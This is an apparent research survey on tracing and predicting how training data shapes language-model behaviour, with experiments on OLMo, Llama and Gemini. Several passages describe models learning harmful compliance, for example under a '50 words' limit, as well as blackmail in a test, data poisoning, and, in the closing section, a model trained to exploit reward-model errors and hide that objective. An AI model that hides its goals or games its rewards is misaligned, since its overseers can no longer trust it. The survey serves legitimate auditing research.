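Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri avoid gradients altogether in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by an interpretability company. Their method compares a model before and after DPO. Let $h(x,y)$ be the average activation, in one layer of the earlier checkpoint, over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Each preference pair then has a difference vector, and so does the behaviour:

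$$v_i=h(x_i,y_i^{+})-h(x_i,y_i^{-}),\qquad b=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[h(q_k,r_k^{\text{after}})-h(q_k,r_k^{\text{before}})\right]$$

Each $q_k$ is a prompt on which the two checkpoints behave differently, and $r_k^{\text{before}}$ and $r_k^{\text{after}}$ are the checkpoints' responses to it. The score of a pair is the cosine similarity between $v_i$ and $b$, which is high when the preferred response differs from the rejected one in the same way that the model's new responses differ from its old ones.

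Goodfire calls $b$ a probe. More often, a probe is a classifier trained on activations, and this is how Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, use the word. They had a larger OLMo model write responses that strongly showed a behaviour and responses that strongly lacked it, then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two apart. With $\hat w$ as the direction it learned and $\mu$ as the average activation over the training set, an example $x$ scores

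$$s(x)=\hat w^{\top}\left(h(x)-\mu\right)$$

SFT examples have no rejected response to subtract, so for their activation-difference method Rosser and Lee used the shift in an example's activations between the model before SFT and the model after it. They then measured how closely the direction of that shift matched the direction of the shift on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

An LLM judge is simpler still. A language model reads each training example and rates how strongly it would encourage the behaviour. The method needs the training data but not the weights, so it is a black-box tool.

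Probes, activation differences and judges all measure how closely a training example resembles a behaviour. They don't estimate what would happen in a different training run, so any evidence that high-scoring examples cause the behaviour has to come from retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method predicts retraining in general. Researchers draw random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, train a model on each, and record its output $f_q(S_j)$ on a query $q$, for instance its loss on a test sentence. If $\tau(i,q)$ is the method's score for example $i$, its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores in it:

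$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\left(\left\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau(i,q)\right\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \left\{f_q(S_j)\right\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation. A score of 1 means the method put all the retrained models in the right order.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) computed the LDS for four methods in *Bergson*, an open-source library of attribution methods. They fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 queries.

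| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through every step of the training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Splits the run into a few segments and treats each as uniform | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function on the finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly perfect here, but it has to go through the training run itself, so an auditor can use it only on a run they can repeat. Quirke and colleagues also tried it on a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on biosecurity text. Filtering out the highest-scoring 10% of training tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on biosecurity questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

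The LDS needs hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models. A method could also get a good LDS without being tested on the removal an auditor has in mind, which is deleting every document that teaches a fact. If any one of 20 documents is enough to teach the fact, a random half of the data will omit all 20 about once in a million draws, so nearly every retrained model knows the fact. Adding up the documents' scores also predicts the wrong effect in this case, because deleting one of the 20 does nothing but deleting them all removes the fact.

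### Benchmarks with known sources

A check that takes less computing than retraining is to mix known examples into the data and see whether an attribution method finds them. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, did this for unsafe content and for facts, and also tested how well attribution methods select useful training data. No method was best on all three tasks, and simple alternatives often did as well or better. In choosing pretraining text for a 1-billion-parameter model, a classifier that rates how educational a page is raised average benchmark accuracy from 49.8% to 50.6% in the later of two stages. Gradient similarity reached 50.3% and took about ten times as much computing as the classifier.

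For the unsafe-content task, Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. They scored each method's ranking of the examples by average precision, which is 1 if every unsafe example comes first. Then they made the task harder by adding safe refusals of toxic requests. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score for LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37, and the score for similarity between activations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. WildGuard, a ready-made safety classifier that does not examine the trained model, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods' rankings apparently reflected the topic and style of unsafe conversations, so the methods also flagged the safe refusals.

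In the facts task, the methods had to find the documents behind a false statement. Jiao and colleagues swapped names in the documents, such as Google for Microsoft, to stop methods from succeeding by matching words. BM25, the word-matching score that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, placed 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50 for the Llama model, and gradient similarity placed 63%.

BM25 did far better in a benchmark from October 2026. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so that only the documents stating a fact could have taught it. Some facts defined made-up functions that always return the same value, and others were arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The benchmark varies one property of the dataset at a time. When the number of documents per function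 rose from 1 to 50, the share of true sources recovered by TRAK, a gradient method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. BM25 performed well throughout because the made-up function names appear in both the question and its sources.

A low score for one of 50 equivalent documents is not necessarily a mistake, since deleting it alone would change almost nothing. But Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to something else. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. If one uses the negative log-odds $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead, the gradients are related by

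$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Once the model has learned a fact well, it assigns a probability $p$ close to 1 to the token that states the fact, and the factor $1-p$ shrinks that token's gradient to nearly zero. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining signal with irrelevant words. Using log-odds gradients and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

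Yu and colleagues then ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of facts. Removing the documents that standard EK-FAC ranked highest cut the retrained model's accuracy by 30%, and making both changes to EK-FAC increased the drop to 46%. For TRAK, switching to log-odds gradients alone increased the drop from 8% to 40%. So part of the poor record of gradient methods comes from a fixable fault, at least for facts with a one-word answer. A tendency such as agreeing with the user has no single token that states it.

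### OLMo 2 and harmful requests with a word limit

Goodfire applied its method to a behaviour that appeared by accident. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both after SFT and after DPO. But if the user adds "(no more than 50 words)", the DPO model complies in 95 of 100 attempts, and the SFT model in none. Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in a public collection of real chatbot conversations and tested 120 such prompts from it. They generated 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini score them. The jump in compliance is larger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

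To build the behaviour vector, the researchers had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They kept the 150 requests that only the DPO model complied with, and only when the formatting instructions were included. Adding the vector to the SFT model's activations made it comply more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but hardly changed its answers to those without one. The vector therefore seems to capture this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

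They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest, it is the other way round. They reran DPO from the SFT checkpoint for each change to the data.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
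| Swap preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse school mathematics |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data. Goodfire also compared the probe's ranking with random removal, LESS, and a GPT-5-mini judge that rated how much more toxic the preferred response was than the rejected one. At 30,000 pairs, the probe performed best both when removing pairs and when swapping labels, but the judge and LESS did better with the smallest removal. An auditor therefore has less reason to prefer the probe for identifying a handful of responsible examples than for cleaning up a dataset.

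Scoring the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours ($30) with the probe and 128 GPU-hours ($320) with LESS, while the judge cost $500 in fees. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 requests that the probe and LESS both used. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests, with and without the formatting instructions, from both checkpoints. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. At the judge's price per training response, that scoring alone would have cost about $2,100, although these answers may have been shorter. The judge did not need the 150 requests, so it may have been the cheapest of the three methods for a single behaviour.

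Of the three changes, removal gives the clearest evidence about the cause. Swapping the labels also trains the model on 30,000 pairs with the opposite preference, which could reduce the behaviour even if the original pairs had not caused it. Dropping four of the 20 models that wrote the responses removes far more data, which would be over a third of all pairs if the models had contributed equally. The 84% is also the best of several attempts, since each way of ranking the pairs picked out a different set of four models. Removing the top pairs left 37% of the harmful answers, so either the ranking missed some of the responsible pairs or the rest of the data also contributes to the behaviour.

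### Seven habits in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee expected a similar result from OLMo 3's SFT data. They could not afford to rerun the full stage, so they built what they call a speed-run. They took the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training and fine-tuned a LoRA on 1% of the SFT set for OLMo 3's reasoning model, about 25,000 examples. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training than before it:

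- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards liberal political answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, probes, activation differences and a judge, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model.

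Refusal was the only behaviour that fell reliably further than it did when random examples were removed. The cause of validating feelings looked easy to find, since about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings any less. Filtering the data with a probe seemed to remove the references to ethical frameworks, but that model also scored like one without SFT on every other behaviour, probably because the retraining had failed to turn it into an assistant.

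Rosser and Lee checked that their methods could work at all by making a dataset with a known bad source, mixing 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice produces emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrowly bad examples gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to remove.

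| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Financial examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

With 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is within sampling error. EK-FAC found more of the financial examples than activation differences did, yet removing the examples it chose helped much less. Counting how many bad examples a method finds, as many benchmarks do, can therefore be misleading about how much removing them would help.

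The control rules out broken methods, but it is a much easier problem than the real one because half the examples were bad and anyone reading them could tell which. The judge's prompt may also have suited the control better. For every behaviour, it included an instruction to ignore an example's topic and look for signs such as uncritical compliance and deference, which makes much more sense for reckless advice than for bold text.

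Two further experiments support the main result. Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on science and reasoning problems alone. All the behaviours except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. When they stripped the bold markers from the training data, the model still used bold in as many answers as before.

This last result is in some doubt. A commenter on the post attempted a quick replication with Claude's help and found that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold. But the commenter could not reproduce the original starting point. The mid-trained model used bold in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment, possibly because the questions were different.

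### Why removal worked in one study and mostly failed in the other

Removing training examples worked only for harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and refusal in OLMo 3, which both concern whether a model turns down a request. Examples that teach this are fairly distinctive, and the coding-only run shows that unrelated data does not teach it. Refusal returned when Rosser and Lee added back to the coding-only model the quarter of the data that their methods ranked highest for refusal. Coding problems alone were enough to produce most of the other behaviours, so deleting any tenth of the data could not have removed them. This suggests a test that takes little compute and can be run before any attribution, which is to train on a subset of data unrelated to the behaviour. If the behaviour appears, a search for a few responsible examples will probably fail.

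Rosser and Lee think many of the habits were in the model before SFT. OLMo 3's mid-training data already contains instructions and reasoning traces, and SFT may just have made the model act as an assistant more consistently. When they started the mid-trained model's answer with "Okay, ", as its reasoning traces often begin, it became more like the fine-tuned model on most behaviours. The gap closed completely for some behaviours, but refusal did not increase at all. They also repeated the removal test for two habits on a model that had skipped mid-training. Removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, though some of those models were also worse assistants in general.

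However, a behaviour's presence before training can't fully explain why removal fails. Before DPO, OLMo 2 could already comply with harmful requests, since adding a vector to its activations made it do so. Removal still worked, presumably because little else in the preference data encouraged compliance. Validating feelings is the opposite case. Rosser and Lee cut off answers just before the habit appeared and had both models continue them. The results indicated that SFT had taught the habit, but removal failed.

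Behaviours learned in DPO might be easier to trace than those learned in SFT. DPO learns only from the contrast between two responses, so much of what they share cancels out, including the topic, which misled the attribution methods in DATE-LM. An SFT example teaches everything in the response at once, including tone, layout and reasoning style. But the stage alone does not determine how hard tracing is. Refusal was removable at the SFT stage, and causes at the DPO stage can be diffuse, as with the brand preferences that Parikh found growing there although the data hardly mentioned the brands. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* attributes most safety-relevant traits of the Gemini models to pretraining and SFT together, not to later stages. If other developers' models are similar, most of their safety-relevant traits also come from stages where tracing may be harder.

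The existing experiments do least to rule out the difference in the size of the training run. Goodfire retrained on the full preference set. Rosser and Lee's speed-run gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released OLMo 3 model. A short run may mostly bring out habits the model already has. A run with a hundred times as many examples might teach new habits, which removing examples could then prevent. The positive control shows only that a small fine-tuning run can teach a behaviour when half the data pushes towards it. Settling the question would require rerunning the whole SFT stage without the highest-ranked examples.

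Other experiments suggest that deletion is itself a weak intervention. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes fine-tuning the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, paired either with OLMo's original responses, which came from two other reasoning models, or with new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the Gemini responses passed on two odd traits: doubting that the year is 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

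The team then tested the effect of the 734 prompts where either the Gemini or the OLMo response mentioned a date. The model doubted the date when it was trained on Gemini responses to those prompts and OLMo responses to the rest, but not when the two were swapped. However, when the team deleted the 734 prompts and kept Gemini responses to the rest, the doubt remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

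Retraining without those 734 examples would have ruled them out as a cause, although they were enough to produce the trait and changing them was enough to prevent it. Deletion seems to fail here because the other Gemini responses also encourage the trait, and only examples of the opposite behaviour counteract it. That would also explain why swapping labels in OLMo 2 had a larger effect than removing the pairs. Google DeepMind concludes that attribution by removal works for behaviours that depend on a few examples, but fails when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour.

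Deleting the highest-ranked examples and retraining can show only whether they were necessary for the behaviour. To test whether they are sufficient, an auditor has to add them to training data that does not otherwise produce the behaviour, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal.

### Social reasoning and OLMo 3's pretraining data

Attribution to pretraining data is much harder to check, because a retraining test would mean repeating the most expensive stage of training. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Georgia Tech, used TrackStar to trace abilities of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to kinds of pretraining text. The researchers considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret, so they sampled about 5.7 million documents from 576 categories, each combining a topic and a format, and averaged the scores within each category.

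They did this for four multiple-choice tests, which covered social reasoning, science reasoning, social science knowledge, and science and technology knowledge. Scores across the categories for SocialIQA, the social reasoning test, correlated at no more than 0.22 with those for any other test, while the other three correlated with one another at up to 0.86. The literature, social life and customer support categories helped on SocialIQA, whereas technical documentation helped most on the others. By this measure, the social science test looked more like the science and technology test than like SocialIQA.

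The sample leaves out about 13% of the documents, including code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, because the categories were designed for web pages. Those are likely sources for the science tests, so the contrast between social and scientific reasoning is based on incomplete data for the scientific side.

Matlin and colleagues used machine unlearning instead of retraining the model, although Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents their check as a test of what happens if the influential data is deleted. They trained a small LoRA addition to make the finished model forget chosen documents while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared forgetting the highest-scoring documents with forgetting random ones from the same topic.

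On SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage than forgetting random ones ($p\approx10^{-5}$). The evidence for such a difference was weak for knowledge of science and technology and absent for social science. On science reasoning, forgetting the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage. Even the SocialIQA result does not show what would have happened if the model had been pretrained without those documents. Unlearning pushes a finished model away from certain texts, which can damage any abilities it uses for both those texts and the test. A model trained without them from the start might have learned the same social reasoning from the rest of the 6 trillion tokens.

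## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

Attribution starts from a behaviour already seen in a trained model. Anyone predicting the effects of a dataset before training has to say which behaviours will change and in which direction.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, which describes experiments on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, explains why prediction is a harder test. After DPO, the model would go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. The researchers ranked the preference pairs with the activation method that Goodfire had used on harmful compliance in OLMo 2. In the top pair, the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses, which could explain the behaviour, but in the bottom pair the preferred response is the refusal. The ranking doesn't show why the model followed one pair and not the other. It would also put some pair first for any behaviour, even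 one the model never learned. To predict the outcome, a method has to add up the opposing effects of all the pairs and get the sign of the total right.

The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) condenses a dataset into a steering vector, adds it to a model not yet trained on that dataset, and asks the model a question, such as what its favourite animal is. The test datasets included some built to make a model favour pandas or Ronald Reagan. The method can only find side effects that the auditor thinks to ask about. Two later studies, both using OLMo 3's preference data, tried to predict many changes at once.

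### How "Anatomy of Post-Training" makes a prediction

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes Goodfire's method, called predictive data debugging, and applies it to the 260,000 preference pairs in Dolci, OLMo 3's post-training data. According to Parikh, the preferred response in half of these pairs comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so the two responses differ in many ways that nobody chose.

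The model in the main experiment was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data. They then took these steps:

1. Run both responses of each pair through the model. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations into about 65,000 features, and the researchers record the share of each response's tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, one of which covers Judaism and Christianity.
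3. Score each pair $i$ on each group $R_m$ by counting the features that appear in only one of the two responses:

$$u_{i,m}=\frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g\in R_m}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>0.01]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>0.01]\right)$$

4. Average the scores over many pairs. A positive average predicts that DPO will strengthen the concept, and a negative one that DPO will weaken it.
5. Run DPO, have the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after it, and measure how much each group's activity changed.

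In the formula, $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ are the shares of tokens on which feature $g$ is active in the preferred and the rejected response.

The researchers also sort the pairs into 512 topics and compare the average score inside each topic with the average outside it, to find where in the data a lesson comes from. This cancels differences that run through the whole dataset, such as preferred responses being longer. A second version of the method starts from the prompts and can detect, for instance, that preferred responses flatter the user only when the question is about physics.

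The reported R² of 0.9 measures how well step 4 agrees with step 5. Across groups of features, the difference between preferred and rejected responses accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the model's answers changed. This result comes from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and one dataset, Dolci. The version that starts from prompts had an R² of 0.58, probably because many of its prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data.

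This is a narrower result than predicting behaviour. The same autoencoder supplies both the prediction and the outcome, and the test prompts come from the training data. Some agreement was also to be expected, since DPO trains on this same contrast. The concepts that stood out across the dataset were mostly formatting, stock refusals and an assistant-like tone. A few large shifts in such concepts could produce a high R² even if the predictions for smaller shifts were poor. Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes the figure more broadly, as agreement with "what the model actually learns".

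### The goblin test

Bhalla and colleagues also trained a model to mention goblins. They rewrote about 87,000 of Dolci's SFT responses, 5% of the total, to include the word "goblin". They also replaced 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which only the preferred response mentioned goblins. They had to change the SFT data as well because DPO is poor at teaching a habit that the model almost never shows beforehand. After both stages, about half of the model's answers to a set of reasoning and mathematics tests mentioned goblins.

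They then repeated DPO on the poisoned data with four countermeasures:

- Inoculation prompting adds a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model learns to mention them when asked and not in general.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards goblins during training, which likewise leaves it less to learn.
- Token filtering leaves the goblin words out of the training signal.
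- Reward shaping adds a term to the DPO loss, which becomes $-\log\sigma\left(\beta\Delta+\lambda(s^{+}-s^{-})\right)$. Here $\Delta$ is the contrast that DPO normally trains on, and $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ measure how strongly the two responses express the habit. When the preferred response has more goblins, the extra term already accounts for the preference, and the model has less reason to change.

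All four methods greatly reduced the goblins. They also reduced planted habits such as excessive cheerfulness and overconfidence, although token filtering worked less well on these habits because they are not tied to particular words.

The goblin experiment in the paper tests only whether Goodfire can fix a known fault, though Goodfire presents it as evidence that it can also find one. To measure goblin content, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write responses with and without goblins and took the difference between the activations for the two sets, so they already knew what they were looking for. A test of finding the fault would give the poisoned data to someone who did not know what was in it. Goblins in 5% of preferred responses would probably stand out, so a subtler habit would make a better test.

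### Side effects in the unmodified data

Bhalla and colleagues found groups of pairs in the original Dolci data that reward compliance with harmful requests, often ones framed as fiction. They predicted that DPO would weaken the model's safeguards, and it did in all four models they tested. The table gives the average share of harmful responses across several safety benchmarks. The 70-billion-parameter model was trained on the preference data of Tulu 3, an older Ai2 project, and the others were trained on Dolci.

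| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

The deleted 5% were the pairs in which the rejected response looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. Deleting them undid the damage in every model. This is good evidence that such pairs caused it, although the researchers don't report deleting a random 5% for comparison. They chose the pairs with a refusal direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts, so the result doesn't show that they could have found the right pairs using the autoencoder's groups. Reward shaping had a larger effect but also made the models more cautious. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 complied with 98% of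 harmless requests after ordinary DPO and 80% after reward shaping.

The version that starts from prompts found stranger behaviours that the data would teach, such as writing a genre of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of four such behaviours and found that DPO had strengthened all four in Llama-3.1-8B. They then tried to prevent DPO from strengthening them.

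| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | After deleting suspect pairs | With reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
| Features of the fan-fiction genre (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 or 3.91 | – |
| Naming the benchmark a description refers to | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

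The table shows reward shaping at its best setting. The best attempt at removing invented links undid only 15% of the increase, and was the only statistically significant reduction of the four. For physics, reward shaping undid 44% of the increase in praise.

The deletions also test, through retraining, where the behaviours came from. For the fan fiction and the benchmark names, the researchers deleted the group of prompts their method had identified, and the behaviour ended up slightly stronger than after ordinary DPO (3.91 and 28%). The method correctly predicted that these behaviours would grow, but the pairs it identified were not necessary for the growth. Goodfire nevertheless advertises that the method identifies the examples responsible. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SFT data, which contains a much larger group of such stories, had already taught the genre,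 and that other preference pairs then amplified it.

The researchers picked these four behaviours from a long ranked list because the behaviours were striking. They do not report how many of the other predictions on the list failed, so the method's false alarm rate is unknown.

### OLMo 3's values

In the workshop paper *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted changes in what a model prioritises when a question has no single right answer. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* is a longer account of the same work. They measured these priorities with an existing test of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. The values include "trauma responsiveness", "luxury" and "intellectual property rights". A language model scores each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favours each of the two values, and the value with the higher score wins.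 A statistical model like the one behind chess ratings then turns the wins and losses into a ranking of all 265 values.

The researchers ranked OLMo 3's values after each training stage. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the rankings, perhaps because it only rewarded the model on tasks that could be checked automatically.

To predict the changes from the preference data, they first found a direction $w_v$ in the activations for each value $v$, using example answers that favour or oppose it. They then measured how far the average preference pair points in that direction:

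$$\hat{\Delta}_v=w_v^{\top}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i,y_i^{+})-h(x_i,y_i^{-})\right]$$

As before, $h$ is the average activation over a response. The size of $\hat{\Delta}_v$ means little by itself because all the directions share a component that almost any dataset would match, so Sun and colleagues used only the order of the values. For DPO, they report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes.

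Most of this success probably comes from detecting a single change, a drop in refusals. A model expresses some values most strongly by refusing. It can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by declining to copy a book. When DPO makes a model refuse less, all of these values fall together, so a method that detects only the drop in refusals will put many of the 265 in roughly the right order. Sun and colleagues conclude that their method is probably doing this, which would make the correlation closer to evidence of one correct prediction than of 265.

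The researchers also wrote a second version of the test, with questions less likely to prompt a refusal and example answers that contained no refusals. The predictions still beat chance in most cases, but the values continued to move together along a general line from safe to unsafe. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suggests that the approximations were too simple.

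Two of the paper's experiments show that the average difference between preferred and rejected responses can be a poor guide to what training will do. In the HH-Harmless dataset, the preferred responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model. Training made OLMo 3 less safe, because even the preferred responses were much less safe than what the model would have written itself. In the other experiment, the researchers trained on 16,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, once as labelled and once with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the average difference without changing its size, but the swapped labels, which favour refusal, changed the model's values more.

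### How the two studies compare

Both studies found that DPO on Dolci makes models comply with more harmful requests, and that this effect is predictable from the preference data before training. This is the best-supported prediction so far, since the two teams used different methods and tests. It is also fairly easy to make, because pairs in which the preferred response complies and the rejected one refuses are simple to recognise.

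The two main numbers are not comparable. The R² of 0.9 describes changes in the same features used to make the prediction. The values study used a separate language model to judge the answers, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also tested a much simpler baseline that replaces the activations with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The embeddings came from an OpenAI model that has no access to the model being trained. They predicted changes from SFT better than activations did, but activations were better for DPO. Embeddings failed to predict that a dataset of buggy code would lower some safety-related values, because the text looks like ordinary programming. Activations predicted that change moderately well.

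Goodfire argues that its method has an advantage over having a language model read the data, because the reader has to guess what the trained model will learn. Bhalla and colleagues do not report a comparison with such a reader, which may be hard to beat. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to collect 6,575 small SFT datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. On a sample of 64, machine-learning researchers identified the side effect 63% of the time and a frontier language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

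Some effects of training on Dolci are harder to predict. When Parikh asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to choose a sauce, the probability that it chose pesto was 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO. DPO also shifted its choice of brands, although the preference data contains hardly any comparisons between brands. To predict these shifts, a method would have to detect a general taste in the preferred responses and work out which sauce or running shoe a model with that taste would choose. Neither study attempted such a prediction.

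The method is largely untested on training stages other than DPO. Goodfire opens its announcement by promising to predict the effects of reinforcement learning, but all the predictions it reports are for DPO, and it lists SFT, mid-training and reinforcement learning as future work. Extending the method will require changing it, because reinforcement learning has no fixed pairs to average beforehand and pretraining text has no rejected alternative to subtract. The values study worked around the missing alternative for SFT by comparing each example with the model's own answer to the same prompt, with mixed results.

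No group outside Goodfire has published a replication of the R² result. Ai2 described the work in September 2026, but its article relies on Goodfire's experiments and interviews with the researchers. Goodfire sells tools based on the method through Silico, its platform for designing models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Dolci and the OLMo checkpoints are public, so another group could repeat the measurement on OLMo 3 without Goodfire's help.

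## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

In a blind audit, unlike in the goblin experiment, the auditors do not know what the model's trainers planted in it. They must decide what to look for, and the trainers grade their answer afterwards.

### The 2025 auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a blind audit at Anthropic. A "red team" of researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective, and four "blue teams" then tried to identify the objective.

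The objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a network that predicts human ratings, and developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. If it makes systematic mistakes, the assistant can learn to exploit them. The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette.

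The researchers first trained Haiku on generated documents, such as blog posts and academic papers, that present the 52 mistakes as real. This taught the model about the mistakes but did not make it exploit them. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52. The model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, so they also trained it to hide this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

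The red team had to check that the model had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. They tested it on the five mistakes they had left out of the second stage, and it exploited those too. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the documents describe language models exploiting these mistakes, and the model might have been copying the descriptions. In a further test, the prompts described reward-model mistakes that appear in none of the documents, and the model exploited those as well.

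All four blue teams could investigate the model, though some had more access to it than others. Three also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the red team showed the blue teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and which other bad behaviours had the same cause. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

### How the winning teams found the objective

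The winning teams all found the very small part of the training data that discusses reward-model mistakes. They could then get the full list of these mistakes by reading those documents or asking the model for everything it knew on the subject.

Auditors got some of their clues by talking to the model. When they had it rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. When those words looked like a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes wrote that it should not mention reward models.

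The best-performing team found the documents in 90 minutes with one researcher, while *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours. That team used a sparse autoencoder. They gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and searched the active features. One of these features responded most strongly to the documents about reward-model mistakes.

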